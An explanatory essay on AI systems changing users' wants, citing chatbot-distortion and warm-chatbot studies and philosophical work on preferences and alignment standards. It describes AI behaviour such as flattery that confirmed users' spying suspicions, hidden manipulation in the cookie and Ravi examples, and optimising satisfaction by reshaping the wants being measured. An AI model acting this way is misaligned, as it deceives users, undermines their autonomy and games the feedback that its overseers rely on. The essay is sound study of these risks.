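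So the study mostly measures potential. A conversation in which someone keeps asking the chatbot whether they are a good person gets a moderate rating for value judgements, whether or not the answers change anything. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

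Flattery was the most common way chatbots risked distorting users' beliefs. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or the government were spying on them. The chatbot told them that ordinary coincidences were proof, and they built further suspicions on each confirmation. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how suspicious these users would have become on their own, or with a friend who agreed with them.

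The researchers also searched for signs that harm had actually happened:

| Kind of distortion | What counted as a sign | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The user adopted a false belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Actions | The user did what the chatbot suggested and regretted it | 0.018% |
| Value judgements | The user expressed regret about a judgement taken from the chatbot | None found |

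The regrets were often about messages the chatbot had written for users to send to partners or relatives. One user said afterwards, "it wasn't me". This kind of regret suggests that users' wants had stayed the same and that the messages didn't match those wants.

The empty row is weak evidence on whether chatbots change values, because the method depends on users recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. If a chatbot had thoroughly changed what someone cared about, as the videos did with Bob, that person might see nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point, comparing such users to people who lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later. The ratings are also rough. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

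The users' reactions may be the most worrying result for developers. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. So some real users reward this behaviour, as the simulated ones did, although they may just like being able to hand a decision to someone else. The researchers also tested a model of the kind that scores a chatbot's replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for distortion.

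### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The best evidence that an AI can change what people want comes from two trials that Kirk and colleagues ran in the United Kingdom. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants to be friends. They found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour. Shifting the activity in that direction made the model joke, claim feelings and talk about itself, while shifting it the opposite way made the model formal and distant.

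This gave them five versions of the same chatbot, from −1 for the coldest to +1 for the warmest, with the unaltered model at 0. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults to one version and to either personal or political topics. Participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

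People found the warm chatbots more engaging at first, by 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. It shrank partly because people tired of the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation. But about half of the change came from people getting to like the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per conversation. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

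Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, the researchers asked how sad people felt when the conversations ended, and sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It grew over the month with every version, and faster with the warm ones, while people felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting growing without a matching growth in liking, much as Berridge and Robinson describe in addiction. However, most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness at a goodbye rather than a growing craving.

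At the end of the month, the researchers also asked participants how much they wanted AI companionship in the future. Those who had talked to a warm version of the chatbot scored almost 6 points higher than those who had talked to a cold one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, the chatbot's manner must have caused the difference. Its manner therefore changed what people said they wanted, and the warm version's effect relative to the cold one would suit a company selling AI companions.

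The change could have several causes. Warm chatbots also made people more likely to see the AI as a friend and to believe that AI systems are conscious. Someone who comes to think that a chatbot has feelings may want its company for that reason, just as Omar rated cycling lower after hearing about the tram. People also reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they later did. Because the trial set a daily schedule, it couldn't measure how often people would have returned on their own.

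The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and their attachment rose or fell. In 23% of them, attachment rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. Some people would show this pattern through random ups and downs alone, and it also occurred with cold chatbots, so the random assignment gives a better estimate of what warmth added. Warmth led to one extra person with the pattern for every 23 people, or about 4 percentage points. Compared with discussing politics with a cold chatbot, having personal conversations with a warm one, as people do on companion apps, led to one extra person with the pattern for every 11.

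People felt a little better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but the benefit faded over the month. The warm versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who talked about personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics.

Attachment and the wish for companionship both peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones scored higher on relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3 on their scale, fairly close to the setting with the strongest effects. Developers often train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations, where a warm chatbot has its greatest advantage, so ordinary training might keep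 making models warmer.

The trial isn't a test of flattery, because a chatbot can joke and talk about its feelings while telling someone that their business plan is bad, and a cold one can praise the plan.

### What lasts when the AI is gone

A wish for an AI companion matters more if it lasts after the daily conversations end. In Kirk and colleagues' second trial, a single conversation with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship a month later. People who talked every weekday were last measured at the end of the four weeks, so the trial doesn't show whether they still wanted an AI companion a month after that.

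The persistence of late-night viewing on the video platform is hard to interpret for a different reason. By then the algorithm had changed as well as the users, and it was still recommending more celebrity videos. To find out what had changed in the users, researchers would have to restore the old recommendations and see whether the users looked for celebrity videos on their own.

There is clearer evidence that AI has a lasting effect on beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. The paper also cites an experiment in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated language model. In a third experiment it cites, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4%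 of the time when it knew a few basic facts about its opponent. A new belief can change many wants, but researchers would have to measure those changes separately. If a chatbot talked Bob out of a conspiracy theory, he might stop wanting to watch videos about it, or he might keep watching them because he likes the presenter.

None of these experiments measured whether people endorsed the changes in what they wanted. Researchers didn't ask them beforehand how they would feel about changing in that way, or long afterwards whether they were glad they had. The search for regret in conversations with Claude comes closest, but it covers only what people happened to tell Claude.

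A trial of a companion chatbot on people like Ravi could provide better evidence. Researchers could first ask participants how they would feel about wanting to talk to it every evening, then give it to a random half of them for several months, take it away, and question everyone again a year later. They could also compare what Ravi did, such as joining the choir or calling his sister, with what people who never had the chatbot did. If he said beforehand that he would hate to depend on a machine, and afterwards that he was glad of its company, the trial would have shown a lasting change in what he wants, but not which of his two answers should count.

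## The ethics of changing what people want

An AI can change what Ravi wants without harming him. Vaniver thought such changes could be good for people, and the saying about wanting what you have is much older than AI. Epicurus wrote that the way to make a young man called Pythocles rich was to "subtract from his desires" rather than give him more money. The Roman philosopher Seneca quoted this advice more than three centuries later, in about AD 63, and added that it works just as well for honours and pleasures. In *The Handbook*, the Stoic teacher Epictetus told readers who wanted a tranquil life to "wish the things which happen to be as they are".

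Epictetus was talking to the people whose wants were at stake, and they were free to reject his advice. Epicurus's advice is closer to want curation, because he wrote to Idomeneus, a powerful minister, about what to do for somebody else. Seneca uses that advice to persuade his friend Lucilius to give up his showy way of life. He also describes Epicurus's school in Athens, a garden with a sign promising pleasure, where the host served barley meal and water to quench people's appetites. The sign might have misled a visitor who expected a banquet, but he could see what he was served and was free to leave.

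The economist Frank Knight thought that wanting less was the wrong aim. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, Knight (1922) pointed out that if satisfaction is all that matters, the best want is a small one that is easy to satisfy. In his view, ordinary people chiefly want "more, and better wants", and they often pursue what they think they should want over what they would like without being taught. To show that conventions matter more to people than bare needs, he says they will starve or freeze before they adopt another group's food and clothes. But people who do this seem quite attached to the wants they already have.

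The philosopher Voorhoeve makes the more modest claim that people have a central interest in having the preferences they want to have. Voorhoeve proposes judging someone's welfare by their extended preferences, which cover both their situation and the kind of preferences they have in it. By this measure, an AI that helps Mimi lose her craving for heroin gives her something she wants. Voorhoeve grants that the measure has a problem, because extended preferences can change too.

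People sometimes ask others to change their wants. Someone takes an opera course hoping to learn to like opera, and a drinker asks a therapist for help to stop wanting alcohol. Parents can't get a toddler's permission first, but many hope to raise an adult who is glad of how they were raised and able to disagree with them. So changing someone's wants isn't always wrong, but that leaves open whether a person benefits when somebody gives them a want just to satisfy it.

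### An addict with free supplies

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You always have plenty of the drug, and the rest of your day is unchanged.

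Suppose each morning's craving has a strength of 20, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 5 every day. A theory that adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones gives 20 − 5 = 15 a day, or 5,475 a year. That theory implies that Parfit has improved your life, which he finds implausible. An AI that maximised moment-by-moment satisfaction would make the same calculation and start giving people injections, for the same reason that it converted Bob.

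We could try to repair the theory by leaving out desires that a person would rather not have. Parfit rejects this because someone in great pain strongly wants it to end and would rather not have that desire either, so the repaired theory would imply that great pain can't be bad for anyone. His own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once you were one you would prefer to stop, so on this theory the addiction is bad for you however strong the cravings are.

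Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that Parfit's drug example works. You could also consider each morning's injection as a whole, so it isn't clear why the craving for it isn't global. Heathwood also suspects the case is impossible. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so someone who strongly wants the injection during it must be enjoying it. But then the drug resembles a harmless morning coffee that a friend has taught you to love. You may still wish you weren't hooked, but someone with a very strict upbringing who disapproves of innocent pleasures might feel the same way about them. Heathwood thinks such a person is better off having those pleasures.

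Berridge's experiments make Parfit's case look more realistic because they suggest that an animal can want something intensely without enjoying it. Heathwood allows that only one sense of "desire" is this closely tied to pleasure. If so, the morning craving might be a desire in the other sense, and satisfying it might not benefit anyone. An AI that measured desire by how urgently people reach for things would still count the craving.

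Parfit also compares fifty wonderful years with an endless life that offers a few small pleasures a day. He would choose the fifty years, although the small pleasures eventually add up to more. Heathwood defends the endless life step by step. If each of the wonderful years is worth 100, together they are worth 5,000. A life twice as long in which each year is 95% as good is worth 9,500, and most people would prefer it. Repeating this step often enough leads to the drab life, so anyone who prefers the fifty years has to reject one of the steps. Because the argument depends on adding years, it gives an AI no reason to swap Ravi's larger hopes for trivial ones in the years he has.

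### Creating wants and removing them

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, holds that creating a want and then satisfying it does no good, because a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, other things being equal. Only frustrated preferences make a difference. The addict's satisfied cravings then count for nothing, and the frustrated wish to be free of them makes the addiction bad. This seems a better verdict than the one reached by summing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* lists eight works that criticise Fehige's view.

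An AI that removes wants poses a problem for this view. If it makes Ravi forget his unmet wants, he has no frustrated wants left, and if it makes him forget the rest as well, the view implies that he has lost nothing. Fehige could reply that Ravi also wants to remain someone who cares about his sister, but the AI could remove that want too.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines that he is happily married to Sam and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him drop all of these and want only to read about science, and he would be more satisfied than before. The post concludes that taking the pill could be worse for him if he would prefer not to, because satisfying the new desires shouldn't make up for abandoning the old ones.

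People can be wrong about what is good for them, but the post explains why Arneson's case is different. If Dina refuses to see a dentist, she is neglecting her future self, who will hate the toothache whatever she thinks now. The desires that the pill creates will exist only if Arneson takes it, so he isn't neglecting anybody by refusing. The same reasoning applies to Bob. If the AI leaves him alone, he will never become a conspiracy theorist who misses the videos.

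The drawback of this view is that it gives good teaching hardly any credit. If satisfying a newly created want is worth nothing in itself, a child who learns to love the piano benefits only so far as the piano satisfies wants the child already had. The post mentions a compromise in which new satisfactions count but must exceed the losses by some margin, and rejects it because it still imposes too much on people. The compromise fits piano lessons better, though somebody would have to set the margin.

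Heathwood takes the other side on a similar case. A billionaire offers you a new city, career and circle of friends, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will make you want them. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you because it would fulfil more of the desires you would have in it. But he wouldn't accept the offer himself, and he doesn't think refusing is irrational. An AI could therefore let people turn down such offers without first settling which theory of welfare is correct.

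### Contented with too little

Disappointment can also change what people want, though more slowly than these pills do. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World to Fit Your Desires?* describes Faith, who can become an astronaut or take a pill and be content as a pilot. If she would be equally satisfied either way, a theory based only on her welfare score may give her no reason to prefer becoming an astronaut. Most people who miss out on their first choice have to adjust without a pill, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference.

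In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was bothered that the fox's preference changes without his awareness. He contrasted this with deliberate character planning, in which people try to change their own desires, as Epictetus advised. An AI that quietly lowered the fox's interest in grapes would be planning his character for him, and the fox would experience the change just as he does in the fable.

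The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who have had very little for a long time learn to be content with it. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were generally much worse off. The survey measured reported health, not wants, but it shows why an AI shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as proof that nothing is wrong.

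The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described undernourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. They didn't seem angry about this until a government programme encouraged them to see it as something they could change. They then became far more discontented and pressed officials for clean water and electricity. Measured by the share of their wants that were met, the programme had made their lives worse, but few people would say it wronged them. Fehige could answer that the women had always wanted healthy families and that dirty water had frustrated this want. That would justify the programme, but it requires looking beyond what the women had complained about.

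Many people who adjust their wants to their circumstances are being sensible. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many of these preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test for telling them from the bad ones is whether the person would endorse them on reflection. If Faith's eyesight rules out space flight and she comes to love flying, her new preference would probably pass. But someone who has never heard of a better life may also endorse the one she has.

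According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, the fault can lie in the reasoning, because some people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. For example, someone who wanted to work abroad for the adventure, but didn't get the job, might start calling the office at home an adventure. An AI that talked people into new wants by stretching words this way would be giving them a bad argument, even if they felt better for it.

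Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it can't be because they are adaptive. This seems right about the women in Andhra Pradesh, who needed clean water regardless of how they had come to accept going without it. But the cause of a preference still matters when someone else controls what is available. If a landlord lets the heating fail until the tenants stop asking for it, the landlord can't use their silence as evidence that they don't want it.

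### Wants that sellers create

Economists had a version of this argument about advertising. Knight quotes J. M. Clark's remark that within a single business "one department furnishes the desires which the other departments are to satisfy." In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith made this a general criticism of rich economies. He argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, so the urgency of those wants can't justify producing more. He imagined a man whom demons fill every morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. Finding him a shirt would seem kind, but if he had cultivated the demons himself, he might be better off with fewer of them.

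Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusion doesn't follow. Apart from food, shelter and sex, he said, people learn nearly all their wants from those around them. Nobody would long to read novels if nobody wrote any, but this doesn't make literature unimportant. He also argued that no single producer decides what people want, because each has to compete with many other influences.

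Hayek's first point shows that a want isn't worthless just because somebody else caused it. But satisfying that want doesn't prove that a seller has helped anyone, since in Parfit's example, someone who injects people with an addictive drug and then keeps them supplied also satisfies their wants. We would need some other reason to think that novels improve people's lives and the injections don't, and there are many.

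Hayek's second point depends on how many sources influence a person. A shopper sees a hundred advertisements, whose effects partly cancel out. Someone who lives alone and talks to one companion chatbot every evening may have no such variety. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warmer manner was enough to increase people's wish for AI company, and a firm that sells such company would be both creating the want and satisfying it.

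### Second thoughts about one's wants

Even if changing people's wants leaves them better off, one can object that the wants are theirs. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of this idea in 1971. He noticed that people care which of their desires move them to act. An unwilling addict like Mimi takes the drug because of a craving she wishes didn't move her, so in one sense she takes it against her will. A willing addict has the same craving but is happy to be moved by it.

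On Frankfurt's account, an AI would make Mimi less free by strengthening her craving and freer by weakening it. But what a person wants to want isn't always more authentic than what they want. A gay man whose parents taught him that homosexuality is wrong may wish that he didn't desire men. Most people now would say that the wish is the alien part of him, because it rests on a mistake, and that an AI shouldn't remove the desire. Deciding which of his attitudes rests on a mistake takes a moral judgement that Frankfurt's theory doesn't supply.

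An AI could also change both levels at once. If it gave Mimi the craving and made her glad to have it, she would become a willing addict with no inner conflict. In 1995 the philosopher Alfred Mele explained what is wrong with this by comparing two academics. Ann works hard, and her values developed over many years. Beth is more easygoing until her university has her brainwashed overnight into having exactly Ann's values. The next morning they have the same desires and the same opinions of those desires, but only Ann's seem to be her own.

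If Mele is right, whether a want belongs to someone depends partly on how they came to have it. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a person's desire is autonomous if they paid attention to the process that produced it and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. They must also be able to judge this without deceiving themselves. Diana, whose AI trainer nudged her off the sofa, would probably pass this test. The original Bob would fail, since he would have switched off the videos if he had seen where they were leading.

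Children are a problem for this test. A boy who resisted every piano lesson may still become a free adult who loves the piano. One possible answer is that children can't yet judge such things. Another is that it matters whether his parents left him able to give up the piano later. The second answer seems more useful for thinking about AI, because it also applies to adults. A person who has acquired a new want but can still question and drop it has lost much less than Beth has.

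### Alice, Bob and the shared dough

Vaniver's cookie story is a good test because nobody ends up unhappy. Alice and Bob both enjoy their personal cookies without realising that they are sharing the dough. If only their satisfaction counts, there is nothing to object to.

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some say it bypasses a person's reasoning, which the AI doesn't obviously do, since Alice thinks quite hard about raisins. Robert Noggle suggested in 1996 that manipulators try to make people fall short of the manipulators' own standards for what to believe, want or feel. The AI comes closer to this, because it tells Alice and Bob each that the cookie is just for them and lets them misunderstand what they are getting. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses. That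 describes what the AI does to Alice very well, since it relies on her need to get her way and doesn't tell her about Bob.

Parfit notes that theories of welfare differ on whether a deception is bad for someone who never discovers it. If only experiences matter, it isn't bad for Bob. If his desires about his own life also matter, and he wants not to be deceived, then it is. On a third kind of theory, some things are bad for people whatever they want, and Parfit's examples include being deceived and being manipulated. Bob might reasonably not care, since only a cookie is at stake.

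The AI has no good reason to keep the secret from Bob, who would still enjoy his half if it told him everything. It is secretive because Alice would turn the sharing into a contest if she knew about it. Parents often do this with small children, and sparing Bob one of Alice's tantrums is a decent motive. An adult Alice could still complain that the AI was managing her when it could have told her no. And if everyone around her always arranged things this way, she would never have to learn to share.

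Secrecy also removes a check on the AI. In the story, the AI happens to split the dough equally, but if it had given Alice 70%, Bob would still have been pleased with his small personal cookie and had no reason to ask about hers. Employers who keep salaries secret can benefit in the same way. An AI could divide a bonus between Alice and Bob by asking each of them separately how they would like to receive theirs, and both might feel valued whatever the amounts were.

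Getting consent beforehand would solve most of this. On a day without cookies, the AI could ask them whether they would like it to split things equally without making them argue. Alice might agree, since nobody would be taking anything from her at that moment. The AI could then fairly ask about raisins, as long as it answered honestly if either of them asked what happened to the rest of the dough. Asking afterwards whether they were happy would be much less useful, because the arrangement was designed to make them say yes.

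There are also practical reasons to ask. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* points out that violating people's consent tends to leave them worse off and damages trust and cooperation. If Alice found out about the dough, she might suspect a trick the next time the AI asked her an innocent question.

### Who designs the designers

*Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes want curation on the scale of a village. About a thousand people live in a community that uses behavioural science to shape its members from the nursery on. Small children practise self-control with sugar-coated lollipops, which they may eat later if the coating shows they haven't licked them. The adults do what they want, work about four hours a day and seem content. A board of six unelected Planners runs the community and fills its own vacancies.

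The critic Joseph Wood Krutch objected in 1953 that the novel doesn't explain how anyone could trust the people who do the conditioning. C. S. Lewis had argued in the 1940s that the power to shape what later generations value is a power of some people over others. In a 1956 debate with Skinner, the psychologist Carl Rogers asked who would control whom, and for what purpose, and argued that science can't choose that purpose. His question also applies to whoever picks the measure that a curating AI maximises.

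Assuming that the Planner is kind and wise doesn't fully answer these critics. Rulers who satisfy people's wants badly usually find out, because people complain or vote them out. But if they also shape those wants, they can make the complaints disappear without improving anything. A company that trains an assistant on customer satisfaction has the same problem if the assistant can make customers easier to satisfy. Its satisfaction figures would rise whether the assistant did that or served customers better, so the company could honestly believe that its service had improved when it hadn't.

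Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, thinks that something like the Planners' position already exists. Corporate, bureaucratic and political elites decide which values go into AI systems, often with little democratic control. Public votes on those values would help, but they wouldn't answer another of his objections. He imagines a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply. Even if everybody had voted for it, they would be receiving their happiness passively, and he believes that a good life consists largely of succeeding at worthwhile activities. By that standard, Ravi gains more from learning a difficult choir part than from an AI that makes him equally cheerful while he does nothing.

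Someone has to decide which activities are worthwhile. Tasioulas accepts that a person may, like Ruth, have several good options and no best one. People then have a reason to choose for themselves, even if an AI has excellent judgement, because choosing develops their tastes and character.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

Skinner replied to Rogers that parents, teachers, governments and advertisers already control people's behaviour, so anyone who refuses to do it carefully leaves the job to others or to chance. A defender of a curating AI can similarly argue that if every helper changes what people want, we can't blame one for doing it on purpose.

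But ways of influencing people can differ a great deal even if none of them is neutral. Here are some things that an AI could do to Ravi, who spends his evenings on a quiz game and sometimes rings his sister:

| What the AI does | Whom it is meant to benefit | Can Ravi tell? | Can he undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him that the choir needs tenors, and why it thinks he would enjoy that | Ravi | Yes | Yes, he can say no or leave later |
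| Makes the quiz a little duller every evening until he looks for something else to do | Ravi | Hardly | Only if he learns why he got bored |
| Offers him a discount for every evening he spends with it | The AI's maker | Yes | Yes, he can ignore the offer |
| Stops reminding him to ring his sister, so that he comes to rely on it for company | The AI's maker | Hardly | With difficulty, once they have lost touch |

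All of these influence Ravi. So does saying nothing, because then he will probably keep playing the quiz. Yet he could reasonably welcome the first, put up with the third and be furious about the fourth. The second is harder to judge, because he may well be glad to have found the choir and still feel that the AI treated him like a child. It could have told him that it thought the game was taking up too many of his evenings, which would have given him the chance to disagree.

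Openness doesn't always make influence harmless. People may fall for an advertisement even when they know it is one, and a chatbot that announces its friendliness may be just as hard to say goodbye to. An AI also doesn't have to explain every choice of words. A workable standard might be that it avoids any method that, if the person understood it, would stop working or that they would object to. Reminding Ravi about the choir would meet this standard, but dulling the quiz or making Alice the offer probably wouldn't.

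Being able to undo a change also matters more for some wants than for others. Nobody can easily unlearn how to read, and few people would want to. But for most of what an assistant does, being able to reverse its effects protects people from its mistakes. The X users who had followed new accounts could in principle have unfollowed them all, but the platform gave them no simple way to return to their previous feed.

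A way to undo the change also helps only people who might want to use it. If Ravi lost interest in his sister during a year of pleasant evenings with the AI, he would have no reason to press a button that brought back the reminders. The AI could have asked him at the start whether he wanted it to bring her up every few months, even if he had stopped mentioning her. It could also suggest that he tell his sister about the arrangement, so that someone whose wants the AI hadn't been shaping could ask him how he was.

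## Which of a person's changing wants an AI should answer to

Ravi could ask an AI at the start to keep bringing up his sister, then tell it a year later to stop. Whichever instruction the AI follows, it goes against something he asked for. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this problem with a different Alice from the one in the cookie example. This Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food.

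The assistant may have helped change her mind. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although this would have horrified her when she made the first request.

Made-up numbers help to compare the possible answers. The assistant plans Alice's meals for ten weeks. While she is worried about her health, she rates a week of healthy food at 6 and a week of fast food at −8. Once she stops worrying, she rates them at 2 and 9. Without the assistant, she would stop worrying after five weeks and switch to fast food. The assistant could instead end her worry immediately or keep her worried for all ten weeks.

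### Six ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including moment-by-moment satisfaction and its short-sighted version. The table shows the other six. As before, R_θ(step t) is the rating that a person with wants θ gives what happens at step t.

| Whose wants count | What the AI maximises | Alice's ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Sum of R_θ₀(step t) | Healthy food throughout, for a score of 60 |
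| The person at the end | Sum of R_θH(step t) | The AI relaxes her at once and orders fast food throughout, for 90 |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | Sum of P(θ at step t if the AI does nothing) × R_θ(step t), over all θ and t | Five weeks of each, for 75 |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Sum of R_θₜ(step t), using only policies that leave the probabilities of θ₀, θ₁, … unchanged | Five weeks of each, for 75 |
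| One privileged version of the person | Sum of R_θ*(step t) | Depends on which version the designer picks |
| Every version the person could become | Any policy that each of them rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and that no other such policy improves on for everyone | Five weeks of each |

An AI that goes by Alice's initial wants seems to have no reason to change her, because her later ratings don't count. But this can lead to lock-in, where the AI holds a person to the wants they had at one moment. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when it first learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them later.

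The AI may also try to stop people from changing their minds. In another of their examples, a robot and a person cook together in a video game. The person only likes delivering plates, but would start to enjoy handling onions after delivering one. A robot that acts on the person's initial wants might block the way to the onions to prevent this. Asking people again from time to time doesn't necessarily help, since someone the AI has kept from changing may well ask to stay the same.

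People often understand a decision better in hindsight, which is a reason to go by their final wants. But the AI can influence those wants. It would have an incentive to show Bob a conspiracy video even if it planned for only one step, because Bob would rate the video after it had changed what he wants. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary chatbot training resembles this standard, since people rate a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them.

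If an AI answers to the wants people would have developed without it, it allows for their growth but gets no credit for persuading them to want something else. But some people's wants would develop badly without help. If Mimi's craving for heroin would have grown without the AI, the AI would plan to satisfy the larger craving. *Constructive Alignment* accepts such a baseline as a limit on manipulation, but concedes that it isn't enough when a person's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

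Forbidding influence altogether is stricter still. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it would leave the AI no option but to do nothing. It would also rule out tutors and therapy chatbots, which people use because they want to change.

Under the last standard in the table, the assistant must not leave any version of Alice worse off by her own ratings. Worried Alice rates the ten weeks she would have had without the assistant at 5 × 6 − 5 × 8 = −10, and relaxed Alice rates them at 5 × 2 + 5 × 9 = 55. Replacing a week of fast food with healthy food would gain 14 by worried Alice's ratings but lose 7 by relaxed Alice's, and the opposite swap would do the reverse. So the assistant can't change the mix, but it could still offer something that both prefer, such as Freeman's diet drug.

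*Constructive Alignment* objects that in real cases this standard would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is conservative, but suggest that if an AI can't do anything unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it. The standard also gives a veto to versions of a person who would exist only if the AI created them. It might forbid the AI to teach Bob how to check a source because the conspiracy theorist he could have become would hate that.

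### Derek the poet

An AI that ignores people's changed wants can still change what they want, as an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it on his own, but an AI could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates every step at −10.

Suppose that Derek, while he is ambitious, rates each step of writing poetry at 10, and that a step of his old life is always worth 0 to him. Judged by his initial wants, ten steps of poetry are worth 10 × 10 = 100 and ten steps of his old life are worth 0, so the AI pushes him to write, and it keeps pushing after he has come to hate it. Judged by the wants he has at each step, the same life of poetry is worth 10 for the first step and −10 for each of the other nine, which totals 10 − 9 × 10 = −80.

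The result is the same if the AI goes by the wants Derek would have had without it, because he would have kept his ambition, or if it treats the ambition as his privileged want. If the AI goes by his final wants, its best plan is to make him write for nine steps and then stop influencing him, so that he is ambitious again when he judges the outcome. The ambitious Derek gives the nine steps of poetry 90 points, whereas the unhappy poet would have given ten steps −100. The AI leaves him alone only under the ban on influence or the standard that protects every version of Derek.

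Carroll and colleagues think pushing Derek is undesirable, but acknowledge that others may reject this value judgement. Some people would rather be an unhappy poet than a contented clerk. An AI could help Derek find out whether he is one of them by arranging a month of writing that he can easily give up, and by accepting his decision if he stops.

In the 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a compromise in which a person should maximise a weighted sum of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. For Alice, let *w* be the weight of her relaxed self and 1 − *w* the weight of her worried self. A week of healthy food is then worth 6(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, and a week of fast food is worth −8(1 − *w*) + 9*w*. Fast food is worth more only if *w* is above two thirds.

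This lets both versions of Alice count, but it needs a common scale for their utilities, just as adding Alice's utilities to Bob's did. If relaxed Alice's ratings were twice as large, fast food would win at any *w* above one half. If each self's weight depended on how long it lasted, an AI could also bias the result by making the easily pleased self last longer.

### What Alice would want if she knew more

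Perhaps neither Alice should have the final say. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an advanced AI should act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The proposal concerns humanity as a whole and also includes what people would want if they had grown up further together, but the idea can apply to one person.

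In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done as he asked without helping him. Most people would accept that Fred wants box B, because he would agree as soon as he looked inside the boxes.

Yudkowsky uses three measures for harder cases. Distance is how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated want to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. Muddle is how much the person contradicts themselves. For example, someone might complain if they didn't get a banana, but not want it if they did. Alice may be muddled if she would resent the assistant for refusing her a burger but also blame it afterwards for ordering one.

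As distance and spread increase, the case for acting should weaken much faster than the case for holding back. If Alice's distant, wiser selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons she can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill her life with cheesecake, though it might stop someone from destroying all the cheesecakes. When an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the matter open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

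This fits Fred's box better than it fits Alice's burger. Alice already knows that fast food is bad for her, so more facts may not settle which of her wants to follow. Worried Alice and relaxed Alice may also wish to be different people, so making her more like the person she wishes she were requires choosing between their wishes. Carroll and colleagues add that nobody can observe a perfectly informed and unbiased version of a person. An AI would have to construct one, and its designers would have to decide how.

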